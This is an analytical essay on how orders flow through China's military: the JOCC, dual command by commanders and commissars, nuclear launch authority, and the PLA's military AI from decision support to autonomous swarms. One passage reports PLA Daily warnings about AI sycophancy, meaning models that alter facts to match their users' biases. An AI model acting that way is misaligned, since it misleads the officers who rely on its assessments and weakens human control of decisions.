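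If the inference is right, the move gave the title some real authority, because the chief of the Joint Staff Department may still plan operations but no longer controls the centre that sends the orders. Snape thinks the JOCC's new status and the end of the general departments gave Xi a more direct channel to the troops. Xi can't be in the centre all day, so his control in practice depends on the officers on duty there. The purges have removed two senior men who knew this part of the chain: He Weidong, who wore the patch, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the Joint Staff Department.

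### Party committees during a battle task

The party has its own chain of authority alongside the military one, and a reassigned unit can have different superiors in each. In peacetime, the party committee of a conventional missile brigade presumably answers to the committee of its missile base, which belongs to the Rocket Force, the service that runs China's land-based missiles. If the commission then assigns the brigade to the Eastern Theatre for an operation, the brigade commander takes military orders from the theatre, while his commissar may still take party instructions from the Rocket Force. The brigade's committee is supposed to decide important questions collectively, so a disagreement between the theatre and the Rocket Force would also divide the brigade's leaders.

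The party's 2020 regulations are meant to prevent this by specifying which bodies a theatre's party committee answers to and which it directs during a battle task. Snape's account of the regulations doesn't name these bodies. The most natural reading is that the theatre committee answers to the commission and directs the committees of all units assigned to the task, whatever their service. The missile brigade's commander and commissar would then both take direction from the theatre until the task was over.

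Someone, presumably the commission, has to declare that a battle task has begun. Until then, a commissar could argue in good faith that his old superiors still direct him. The brigade also has two possible military superiors, because either the theatre or the commission can command conventional missile units. If the commission sent the brigade an order without telling the theatre, the theatre might plan an attack around missiles that the brigade had already fired.

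Some American analysts doubt that shared command would work well in combat. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) warns that disagreements between commanders and commissars could cause confusion, and that the arrangement may limit quick responses and initiative. It adds that China's leaders see shared command as a strength because it reinforces party control. Both views may be right, since a commissar who can stop a disloyal commander can also slow down a loyal one. *Peace Disease* draws partly on interviews with military personnel from six countries or territories who have dealt with the PLA, but its warning is a forecast, because the PLA has not fought for decades and has never fought under its present structure.

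### The network that carries the orders

In April 2024 Xi's Central Military Commission dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had been the core of China's information warfare since 2016. Its space and cyber arms became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and the commission also created the Information Support Force. All three now answer directly to the commission. According to the Department of War, the Information Support Force oversees the PLA's network information systems and provides communications for the whole military. The Cyberspace Force is responsible for cyberattacks, electronic warfare and psychological operations.

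The PLA has its own fibre-optic cables across mainland China and out to its artificial islands in the South China Sea. In the destroyer example, the Information Support Force would probably look after the lines from Beijing to the theatre and from the theatre to the port. At sea, the ships depend on satellites and radio. The Rocket Force reportedly has its own fibre-optic network, and it is unclear whether the Information Support Force has taken it over.

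A communications force has no formal authority over the orders it carries, but the theatre commander can't carry out an order that doesn't reach him. AI tools along the chain rely on the same networks for their data. Dissolving the Strategic Support Force removed a headquarters between the commission and the people who run these networks. It also left the commission, which now consists of Xi and one general, with three bodies to supervise instead of one.

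An enemy would try to break these links early in a war. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States aggressively target the PLA's classified and unclassified networks with means including cyberattacks, jamming and long-range weapons. They want to create uncertainty about command and to set commissars against commanders and higher headquarters against lower ones. Soviet jamming reportedly cut off Chinese front-line units from their superiors during the 1969 border conflict.

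### Nuclear weapons

China has about 600 nuclear warheads and is producing more, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The US Department of War expects China to have over 1,000 by 2030. Nuclear weapons place the greatest demands on a chain of command, because a single unauthorized launch could start a nuclear war, and a chain that fails after an enemy attack could leave China unable to retaliate.

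*Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) gives the most detailed public account of the chain, based on PLA textbooks, histories and newspapers. Cunningham thinks a nuclear order probably goes from the commission to the JOCC, then to Rocket Force headquarters, then through a missile base to the launch companies. It bypasses the theatre commands. The commission has commanded the missile force directly since 1967, and only the commission can command its nuclear units.

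An order can also skip levels. By the early 2000s the missile force had an automated command system that let its headquarters in Beijing send orders straight to a brigade, a battalion or even a launch company. Distant commanders can watch launch preparations by live video. The textbook purpose of skipping levels is to let brigades receive orders after an enemy has destroyed their base. The same function would presumably let Beijing bypass a base commander who refused to pass on an order.

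#### Who can authorize a launch

According to Cunningham, the top leaders on both the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorize any use of nuclear weapons, and even an alert. This is more collective than the chairman responsibility system. Her source for this requirement is a Chinese book from 2015, two years before the party wrote that system into its charter. It is not publicly known whether Xi could now order a launch alone. The only other commission member left to consult is Zhang Shengmin, a former political officer in the missile force.

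The safeguards further down the chain of command are physical. In peacetime China has kept its warheads apart from its missiles, with most of the warheads in a depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. The depot sends them out only after the leadership raises the alert level. A rogue brigade commander would therefore have missiles but would need the depot's help to get warheads. China probably has technical locks on the weapons as well. Its scientists asked the United States for help with such locks in the 1990s but received no devices, so China probably developed its own or got help from Russia.

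China has put its nuclear missiles on alert only once, in October 1969, when it feared a Soviet attack. Two years earlier, regulations had placed the missile force under the direct control of the commission, which Mao chaired. But the order came from Marshal Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, who was running the army day to day. Cunningham cautions that there is little reliable information about Lin's intentions or the missile force's part in the crisis, and scholars disagree about how much the alert mattered, since China's missiles at the time couldn't reach a Soviet city.

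#### Less time to decide

Separate storage may end for at least part of the force. The Department of War believes China is working towards an early-warning counterstrike, in which it would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads explode. The PLA has probably loaded more than 100 silos with long-range missiles for this purpose, and in December 2024 it test-fired several such missiles in quick succession. A missile can't launch within minutes if its warhead is stored in a distant mountain, so silos kept ready for such a launch would presumably need their warheads in place.

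China's ability to adopt an early-warning counterstrike posture has come sooner than expected. In 2019 Cunningham thought it was probably still a decade away, because China lacked early-warning satellites. China now has satellites that can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre in three to four minutes. Such a missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive from the other side of the world. After allowing time for officers to check the warning and carry out the launch, the leadership might have fifteen or twenty minutes to decide. It would be hard to assemble the Politburo Standing Committee in that time. An early-warning counterstrike therefore favours one decision-maker who is always within reach, regardless of the rules on collective approval. Beijing's affirmation that humans must keep control of the decision does not specify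 how many people must take part.

The purges have reached this chain too. Xi has fired two Rocket Force commanders, other senior officers and a top engineer, and in 2023 he brought in leaders from the navy and air force. The Department of War interprets these appointments as a preference for loyal outsiders. Outsiders have fewer friends in the missile force to protect, but they also know less about missiles and have to rely more on its specialists. Corruption also left some silos with malfunctioning lids, which could prevent a launch even if the crew received a genuine order and obeyed it.

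### If the centre is silent

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between assertive control of nuclear weapons, in which subordinates cannot use them without the leadership's authorization, and delegative control, in which subordinates can act if the leadership is cut off. Cunningham uses the related terms negative control, which prevents any use the leadership has not authorized, and positive control, which ensures that the weapons work when the leadership does authorize their use. Assertive control strengthens negative control but can weaken positive control.

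China's nuclear chain of command is strongly assertive. Cunningham finds that Chinese leaders chose strict control whenever it conflicted with making the force more likely to survive an attack. She knows of no evidence that they have authorized anyone lower in the chain to launch if the leadership is dead. This control greatly strengthens obedience. No general can start a nuclear war on his own judgement, and a faction that won over a missile base would still lack the launch order and, in peacetime, the warheads.

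The drawback is that an enemy who destroyed the leadership might prevent any retaliation, which makes such an attack more tempting. As a precaution, China's missile units can receive orders by radio, cable, fibre and satellite, and officers can deliver orders in person if all of these fail. There are also reserve and rear command posts, but the missile force staffs them only at the two higher alert levels, so they would be empty during a surprise attack in peacetime. These measures help a surviving leader's order get through, but they don't help if no leader with the authority to give it survives.

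The conventional forces probably have more room to act, though the evidence is weaker. A theatre commander with ships already at sea has orders, a staff and a doctrine that sets out his command rights, so he could presumably keep fighting for some time without hearing from Beijing. Snape notes that the reforms put more weight on the theatres' expertise in carrying out the leadership's commands. But the chairman must approve operations, and it is unclear whether a commander who has lost contact may attack a new target, accept a ceasefire or bring his forces home.

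A theatre commander who hears nothing also can't tell whether the enemy has cut the cables, Xi is dead, or Xi hasn't made up his mind. Under assertive control he waits in every case, which is right if Xi is undecided but possibly disastrous if Xi is dead. If control is delegative, he acts on his best guess, and a wrong guess could widen a war that Xi was trying to end. Snape's account of the Work Rules includes nothing about what happens when nobody can reach the chairman. The vice chairman could try to act in his place, but he needs the chairman's approval even to hold a meeting of the commission.

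Chinese leaders will face this choice most directly with submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Nobody can deliver a written order to a submarine at sea if the radio fails, as the Chinese nuclear specialist Wu Riqiang has pointed out, and a boat that leaves port without warheads can't easily collect them later. The leaders have to decide whether the boats carry armed missiles in peacetime and what a crew should do if it loses contact with the commission. Cunningham thinks this may lead them to consider giving crews advance authority to launch, which would let officers use nuclear weapons without a new order from the chairman. If the leaders withhold that authority, an enemy could prevent a launch without finding the submarines, by cutting off the signals from shore.

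## What AI does in PLA command and targeting, and what is left to the commander

Commanders can give advance authority to machines as well as to submarine crews. An officer who sends drones to attack any enemy warship inside a certain area has decided to attack before anyone has seen a ship. But most of the military AI described in public Chinese documents only sorts information and proposes options, and an officer decides what to do with them. This software still affects who controls the army, because an officer who relies on it for his picture of the battle has less effective control than one who can check that picture himself.

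### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, describes three overlapping phases in the modernization of China's forces. Mechanization supplied modern ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatization linked them to sensors and command posts through data networks. Intelligentization, which the PLA is pushing now, uses AI to automate operations and support decisions.

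Suppose a satellite photographs an unknown ship. In an informatized force, a network carries the image to the theatre's operations centre within minutes, but an analyst must compare it with radar and radio reports and tell the commander what the ship probably is. An intelligentized force also needs the network, but software makes the comparison, labels the ship and may suggest which missile battery should fire at it.

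Informatization had shaped PLA thinking since the 1990s, according to Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025), but the 2020 edition of the textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, published by China's National Defense University, treated intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) as the dominant form of future conflict. Although the textbook is good evidence of what officers learn to expect, it is weak evidence of what their units can do.

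The PLA aims to paralyse an enemy by striking the critical points of its military system, such as communications networks, sensors and command posts. It wants AI partly to help find those points quickly, because a team of analysts might need a day to work out which relay station matters most, and by then the enemy may have moved it.

At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, Xi called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for more work on the network information system, to gradually establish an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Sun Zheng, from the commission's strategic planning office, lectured at the session. Xi also demanded better supervision of major projects and stronger party leadership of the army. Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in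 military, Xinhua reports* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command".

The word "gradually" suggests that Xi doesn't think the intelligent military system exists yet. His reported remarks set no date for it and no limit on what a machine may decide. Two weeks earlier, he had called for safe, reliable and controllable AI at the opening of the World AI Conference, according to Xinhua. That month, the PLA's news site China Military Online ran a headline saying he wanted AI always to remain under human control, a phrase that doesn't specify which human. The conference speech was about AI in general and its global governance, so applying it to Chinese weapons is an inference.

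### Three grades of machine involvement

AI can take part in a military decision at three grades:

- **Advice.** Software sorts information or proposes options, and nothing further happens until a person acts. A decision-support system works at this grade.
- **Bounded autonomy under supervision.** A person sets limits, such as an area, a type of target and a time. The machine acts within them while someone watches and can stop it.
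- **Action without a person.** The machine chooses an action and carries it out, and nobody is in a position to approve or stop it.

They differ in what happens if the officer at the screen falls asleep. If the AI only advises, its proposal stays on the screen. With bounded autonomy, the drones carry on and may attack something within their limits. A system that acts without a person works the same way whether or not he is awake.

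Writers in PLA Daily use the common military terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop for roughly the same progression. Im Jaehwan (published in English as Lim, 2026) notes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that in these articles commanders delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene. That fits bounded autonomy well but is hard to reconcile with a human who is out of the loop, because authority to intervene is of little use without the means to do so.

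A weapon can also change grade during a mission. If an enemy jams the radio link to a supervised drone, the drone may turn back or continue its attack unsupervised, depending on a setting that someone chose before launch.

An AI system that only advises can still strongly influence a commander's decision. If it receives 400 radar contacts and shows him the twelve it rates as most dangerous, he will probably consider only those twelve, even though he keeps full formal authority over all 400.

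### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The most detailed public evidence comes from PLA procurement. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals (invitations for companies to bid for work) that the PLA issued from January 2023 to December 2024.

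The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick the AI-related tenders out of a larger set of procurement documents. A language model then translated each tender, and the researchers read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes virtual-reality platforms and data storage as well as vision models and autonomous vehicles, so the 9,000 tenders are not all for AI weapons. They did not count tenders by task or technique because many were vague or covered several at once. The study therefore shows where requests cluster, but not what share of tenders involves each task or technique.

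The PLA has sought AI for **decision support** at several levels of command. Some tenders were for software that would use news, social media and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. At least one was for software to help operational-level commanders plan a response to major events in China or abroad. Others were for help with allocating resources, coordinating different kinds of forces and setting military objectives. Setting objectives is close to the Central Military Commission's own work, so AI support for it raises the most sensitive questions about who controls the army.

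**Data fusion** means combining information from different sources about the same thing. Some of the requests were for cleaning up a weak signal from one sensor, and others were for combining data from several sensors to locate an object. The most ambitious were for merging data from drone cameras, thermal imagers and satellites, including foreign-owned satellites, to follow several moving objects at once.

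**Drone swarms** need software to coordinate them because one person can't steer every aircraft. In one tender, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another tender mentioned deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, for simulations that assign tasks to people or software agents. CSET largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, so its report probably understates the PLA's interest in swarms. The same researchers write in Foreign Affairs that the PLA is developing swarms that can identify, track and coordinate attacks on an enemy.

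None of this proves that a Chinese unit has a working system. After a tender, a company still has to bid and build a system that passes the PLA's tests. The PLA then has to buy enough copies, install them and train people to use them. Probasco and colleagues note that the tenders don't show whether the projects produced anything usable. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers think many were prototypes, and the PLA may expect little from any one of them. Even finished equipment can fail, as the missile silos with faulty lids showed.

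The tenders can also make the PLA look less advanced than it is. They leave out classified projects, and a new command system for the JOCC would almost certainly be classified, so there is least evidence about the top of the chain of command. The tenders are two to three years old, and their deadlines were so short that some of the prototypes could be in service by now. Outsiders can't easily check, because the documents are no longer online and CSET withholds the individual references as too sensitive.

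Other sources name specific systems but don't establish how widely they are used. Defense One (2025) describes a wargaming program called War Skull, whose second version dates from 2020 and can adapt its strategy to different opponents, though its value in real combat is uncertain. It also mentions Aiwu LLM+, a language-model system from a laboratory at an engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that also answers to the commission. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can measure from open sources how much AI the PLA has integrated into its forces. She judged that AI-enabled battlefield command was still a long way off, and named unreliable data, bias, political risk and a lack of talent among the obstacles. Her judgement is more than a year old, and such command may be closer now.

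### One target, from sensor to strike

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding the target, fixing it (locating and identifying it), tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, engaging, and assessing the damage. CSET compared the PLA's targeting tenders with these steps and found that most concern the first three.

Software could find the destroyer by comparing satellite data with the normal pattern of shipping, which it has learned from the position signals that most vessels broadcast. A large object that broadcasts nothing would stand out. The software would fix the object by comparing radar and optical images and labeling it a probable destroyer. It would then track the ship by matching new reports from other sensors to it and estimating its position between reports. The PLA issued tenders for all these kinds of software, which supports the conclusion that it has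 been prototyping AI to advise on finding, fixing and tracking targets. An officer can still reject the label, but if he accepts a wrong one, every later step will be directed at the wrong ship.

There is less evidence of AI helping to choose the weapon and the time to fire. One tender asked for fast, reliable communications to support reconnaissance and fire support across different kinds of forces, which would help pass a target from the sensor that detects it to a weapon that can reach it. Researchers are also working on software that would recommend what to do next. Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2026), at China's National University of Defense Technology, reviewed methods for recommending operational plans, from traditional techniques to AI. An article in the same journal, *指控领域数据中台的大语言模型应用设计* (2026), proposes a design for using large language models to bring scattered data into command decisions.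 In the destroyer example, software that recommends plans might suggest firing eight missiles from two batteries at 14:20. That recommendation would again be advice, and much of the public evidence for such software is research.

Bounded autonomy becomes relevant when a weapon engages its target. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which troops used drone swarms and loitering munitions (drones that circle an area and then dive into a target) for missions including reconnaissance and pursuit against simulated targets. This is better evidence than a tender because the equipment existed and soldiers used it. It doesn't show how much the drones did by themselves, since an operator can steer a loitering munition all the way to its target. The public record therefore makes bounded autonomy in exercises plausible but doesn't prove it. The PLA has also sought technology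 to help missiles distinguish a target from background clutter. A missile that does this in its last seconds of flight makes a small choice that nobody can review, even if a person ordered the launch.

After the strike, the PLA has to find out whether the destroyer can still fight. It has asked for an airborne damage-assessment platform and for algorithms that measure structural damage in drone images. These systems would also give advice, but the advice would have immediate consequences, since a commander who reads that the ship is still dangerous will probably fire again.

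The only public evidence of a Chinese AI running a whole battle without a person comes from a laboratory. CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* describes a program that stands in for the highest commander in large virtual battles when no human commander can take part, and exercises that commander's authority without human interference. The program is useful for running thousands of war games, but its simulated battles differ greatly from real command, where ships break down, reports contradict each other and the enemy does things the simulation's designers never thought of.

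### Chinese officers on automating decisions

Some Chinese officers want AI to do more than advise commanders. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal China Military Science in the summer of 2026 that algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decision-making in real time. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported on his article in August. Zhu's reported wording covers both letting an air-defence battery fire at an incoming missile and letting software order a brigade to attack. Scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology were more cautious in the same journal, proposing that people and machines decide together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

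Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations gave a fuller account in PLA Daily on 12 October 2026. Their view carries some weight because their university answers directly to the commission and trains the PLA's most senior commanders, as the commentary in *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* explains. They described AI's use in intelligence, decision-making, strikes and damage assessment, taking nearly all their examples from foreign forces such as those of Ukraine, Russia, Israel and the United States. They wrote that several armies are building decision-making systems in which AI works through the options and a human makes the final choice.

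Their passage on strikes is more radical. They write that in the traditional method, orders pass down level by level and one operator controls one weapon. With AI, they say, an army loads standard combat rules into its weapons beforehand, and unmanned swarms then coordinate themselves and fill the gaps left by losses. As an example, they say commanders of Russian attack drones only have to mark out the airspace and set conditions before the drones search for targets and attack on their own.

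Once the fighting starts, a swarm with preloaded rules bypasses several levels of command at which officers can now delay or refuse an order. Those officers would have to object earlier, when someone writes the rules, approves them or launches the swarm. A chairman who fears disobedience might welcome that, but he would then depend on the people who write and load the rules.

The PLA's newspaper has also printed warnings about the technology. Li and Ji caution that when algorithms make the assessments, their speed multiplies the harm from a mistake, and they want human review and a traceable chain of responsibility to develop alongside the software. On 5 November 2026, PLA Daily carried an article arguing that AI hides uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it from command. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*,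 reports an earlier warning in the same newspaper about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. If an officer already believes that the enemy will retreat, such a model's assessment could repeat his own opinion.

### Why leaders might want machines instead of officers

In Foreign Affairs, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul also suggest why the PLA is interested in decision support. They write that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and worry that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. AI could help leaders anticipate an enemy's movements and make up for their limited battlefield experience. The researchers add that the PLA may be tempted to use such systems in place of its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

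Leaders can distrust an officer's competence or his loyalty. The reasons given in Foreign Affairs, inexperience and the speed of events, concern competence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) also addresses competence, arguing that Beijing hopes to offset the PLA's lack of modern combat experience with AI, big data and social control. Nouwens raises the possibility that the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty if corruption continues in the senior ranks.

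Distrust of commanders' competence and distrust of their loyalty call for different software. A loyal but inexperienced brigade commander could use a program that shows he has left his fuel depot undefended, but a disloyal one could ignore it. To get around a disloyal commander, Beijing would need machines that take orders from above and act without his help, or software that reports on him. Most of the decision-support systems in the tenders that CSET describes would give commanders better information and plans, which fits a worry about competence better than one about loyalty. A few, such as the system for controlling 80 aircraft, could centralize command enough to address either worry.

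The evidence for any motive is indirect, because tenders describe what the PLA wants to buy but seldom why. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul observe that many of the PLA's ideas resemble American programmes, so the purchases alone can't show distrust of the officer corps. The timing is also inconclusive. The purges that emptied the present commission did not start the AI drive, since intelligentization was already in the 2020 textbook, but they may have made it more urgent. Xi's distrust of senior officers goes back further, at least to the cases of Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou.

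Lim thinks the purges and the turn to AI both reflect Xi's problem of keeping control of an army whose competence he doesn't fully trust. In Lim's view, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were the last men at the top with substantial operational experience. He suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to repair the damage done by his own political control. This interpretation is coherent, but Xi's reported remarks of July 2026 don't confirm it. They fit equally well with an ordinary desire for what rival armies are building.

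### The commander's final say in print

The PLA's public position is that machines assist and human commanders decide. To test how consistently the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, takes that position, Lim collected more than 145,000 of its articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control. He then counted the articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for that decision. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

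The argument in these articles changed little between 2018 and 2026. A 2018 article called the human the "leading factor" in war, however far AI advances. A 2025 article argued that AI can't settle who has authority and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. A PLA Daily article of 3 December 2026 still called human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war.

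Lim searched the full text of each article for terms for AI, command and party control near phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". No person or automated classifier sorted the articles individually, and Lim warns that his numbers measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways and do not reflect a close reading of each article. Such a search could, for example, count an article that only describes how a foreign army keeps humans in the loop. Li and Ji's passage on decision-making is a description of this kind.

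Explicit assertions of human command rose from 45 to 153, while the number of articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems grew from 967 to 2,513 over the same years. The assertions therefore went from about 4.7 per cent of that coverage to about 6.1 per cent. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled, growing nearly as fast as the assertions. The newspaper's insistence on human command has thus kept pace with its interest in military AI, and perhaps grown slightly faster, so the counts give little reason to think that it has become much more worried.

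Lim uses the corpus to answer the claim that AI will replace weak commanders. He finds almost no support for replacement in the newspaper, which he takes as a reason to doubt that such a strategy would succeed. Lim argues that if Xi is using AI as a substitute for commanders, he is imposing it on an institution that has publicly taken the opposite position for years.

That inference is open to question, because PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the commission, which Xi chairs. Lim stresses that nothing appears in it without institutional authorization and that it cannot reveal what individual officers believe. It would be odd to read such a newspaper as presenting the officers' side of a dispute with Xi. He may agree with the formula, or he may tolerate it because it does him no harm. Zhu's article also shows that a serving general can argue for automated decisions in a leading military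 journal, so the PLA permits views other than the newspaper's.

The formula also has a practical weakness. A commander can be meaningfully responsible for a decision only if he had the time and information to decide differently. Suppose a system presents an officer with a new target every ten seconds during an air attack, and he approves all of them. Under the formula he has made every decision, but he may have had almost no control, particularly if he is new to the post and lacks the experience to contradict the software. Officers new to their posts may be common, since Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones.

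### Which commander?

The articles that leave the final decision to "the commander" mostly discuss the battlefield and the military chain of command. In Lim's subset, this operational language is well over twenty times as common as the language of party control. Lim cautions against reading too much into the ratio, because professional and political control overlap in the PLA, and an officer who defends the commander's role may also be defending his profession against political interference.

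The formula rules out the machine as the decision-maker, but it doesn't specify whether the decision belongs to the commander, the commissar, their party committee or the chairman, who can overrule the others.

In a hypothetical case, the party committee of a naval unit has approved a plan to use drones against enemy ships inside a marked area. During the night, the decision-support system detects a valuable target ten miles outside the area and estimates that the ship will be out of range in six minutes. The commander wants to attack, but the commissar thinks that extending the area is an important question for the committee. The exception for emergencies probably lets the commander attack and answer to the committee later. Faster software will produce more such cases, and each one shifts power from the committee to the commander.

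The committee can protect its role by deciding earlier. With bounded autonomy, the important decision is the choice of limits: where the drones may fly, what they may attack and what they do if they lose contact. A committee can debate these the day before, but its members would have to understand what the settings do. If they approve a page of technical parameters because a specialist says it is in order, the collective decision is only a formality.

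The chairman could approve the limits as part of the operation, or he could follow it from the JOCC and tell the unit to stop. The Work Rules clearly give him the final say, but his instruction takes effect only if it reaches someone who can still call the drones back. Lim judges that a commission with two members can't work as a party committee, so the chairman has no functioning committee to debate the limits with him. Lim suggests that Xi may accept this because he thinks political reliability is worth the damage to readiness, or because he sees the commission as increasingly ceremonial now that operational authority runs through him and his personal staff.

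The newspaper's main argument for human command is that a machine must not have the final say because nobody can hold it responsible. That argument fits this arrangement badly. The December article assigns humans the ultimate *zeren*, the accountability that under the chairman responsibility system falls on those who carry out the chairman's decisions and not on the chairman. If Xi ordered the commander in the example to attack outside the marked area and the drones sank a neutral ship, Xi would have made the final decision, but the commander would have to answer for it.

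## The case that a centralized chain makes capture harder

A system that gives Xi the final decision and leaves his officers to answer for it may still have one large advantage, which is that it could keep the army out of the hands of a faction. The argument for this has five premises:

1. A faction that wants the army needs officers who command troops in their own right.
2. Xi's reforms and the chairman's rules have removed most of the posts that gave officers such command.
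3. Data networks and decision-support software let the chairman see and command units past the headquarters in between.
4. AI that monitors personnel makes a plot easier to detect.
5. Uncrewed forces have no personal loyalty to a general.

If all five claims are true, a plotting general has few troops and little secrecy, and a growing number of weapons have no crews who might be loyal to him. The argument could hold without the claims about AI monitoring and uncrewed forces. It would fail if factions did not need troop commanders, or if many officers still had independent commands.

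### Premise 1: a faction needs troop commanders

The main support for this premise comes from political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh looked most closely at seven attempts in Ghana, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. He treats a coup as a coordination game rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of election that the more popular side wins. Each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing, so he acts on what he expects them to do.

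Suppose a brigade commander hears that a group of generals has taken charge in Beijing. If he joins them and they fail, he goes to prison or worse, which we can count as a loss of 10. If he stays loyal and they succeed, he loses his career, which we can count as a loss of 4. He loses nothing if he backs the winning side. If he thinks the generals have a chance *p* of success, his expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) if he joins and 4*p* if he stays loyal. Whatever he thinks of the chairman, he should join only if *p* is above 10/14, or about 71 per cent. If the chairman doubles the penalty for a failed plot, the threshold rises to 20/24, or about 83 per cent.

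Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, according to a review of the book in Australian Outlook. One way to create that impression was to seize the main radio station. Singh also found that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often, presumably because a general's orders and meetings reach more of the army than a captain's. High rank doesn't guarantee success, though. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but their attempt collapsed in three days.

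Other work suggests that troops matter less than the premise implies. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models a coup as a coordination problem among the elite, in which a plotter's influence depends on arms, command and proximity. Extra followers add nothing in this model, and the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rate. This fits what happened in China in October 1976, when a small guard unit arrested the Gang of Four, Mao's radical allies, in a single evening.

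But the men behind those arrests included Marshal Ye Jianying, whom the army's senior commanders respected, and the army accepted the result. A weaker form of the premise still holds, because a group close to the chairman can seize him without an army but then needs troop commanders at least not to intervene. Whether they intervene depends on what they expect one another to do.

### Premise 2: the reforms removed most of the posts

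Kou writes that the four general departments Xi dissolved in 2016 had substantial autonomy and that the commission lacked good means of supervising them. The bodies that replaced them do not have the old departments' status as headquarters. The reforms put an audit office, the military courts and the military prosecutors under the commission. The political and logistics departments had previously directed these units, so a logistics chief could be the superior of the people who checked his accounts.

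At the end of 2017, Xi closed another route to armed force by ending local governments' share in commanding the People's Armed Police. In 2012, Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, had reportedly sent armed police after his former police chief, Wang Lijun, who had fled to an American consulate. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Why China's armed police will now only take orders from Xi* feared that local factions could use the force against the central leadership. However, Wuthnow's 2022 article on the armed police found that local officials down to the prefecture, the level below the province, can still take command in some circumstances, such as unrest or natural disasters.

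Generals also seem to have lost much of their power to advance their followers. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, studied more than 12,000 appointments to top military positions. He found that a career tie to a general on the commission strongly predicted promotion under Hu Jintao but mattered much less under Xi. The restrictions on vice chairmen's meetings and travel are consistent with this loss of power.

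Even so, "most of the posts" is too strong. Xi replaced seven regional commanders with five theatre commanders, and each of the five directs a wider mix of forces than his predecessors did. A defender of the argument can reply that a theatre commander no longer has everything a faction leader needs. He can order ships to sea, but the services train and equip their crews, and he shares authority with a commissar. Lim distinguishes between how much authority a leader delegates and how well he oversees its use. He thinks Xi's reforms mainly reduced delegation and made limited progress on oversight. Reduced delegation is enough to support this premise, but the limited progress on oversight makes the premise about monitoring harder to defend.

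The career of He Weidong, the former vice chairman, raises a harder objection. Wuthnow lists seven purged officers who had worked under him when he commanded the Eastern Theatre between 2019 and 2022. By the time He Weidong fell in 2025, one was executive deputy director of the JOCC. Three others were the Eastern Theatre's commander, political commissar and naval commander, and a fifth was political commissar of the armed police. If these men were a faction, it had members at several successive levels of the chain of command, all of whom had risen under the new rules.

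Wuthnow thinks He Weidong may have organized these officers into a clique, but he doubts that factional strife explains the purges as a whole. He Weidong's commissar in the theatre, He Ping, escaped the purge, and it would have been hard to organize a clique there without He Ping. Of the 43 senior officers whom the Pentagon listed as purged between 2023 and 2025, 18 had served with He Weidong or in the same theatre at the same time. Some of those overlaps are probably coincidence. The reforms didn't stop officers from rising together, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether these officers were plotting, selling jobs or just working with people they knew.

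#### Rival forces and the single chain

Many rulers protect themselves by dividing their armed forces, setting up presidential guards, militarized police or other forces outside the army's command. This strategy is called counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested it with cross-national data and sixteen case studies, and found that coup attempts against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed. This is mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist the coup, and less because the different forces are difficult to coordinate.

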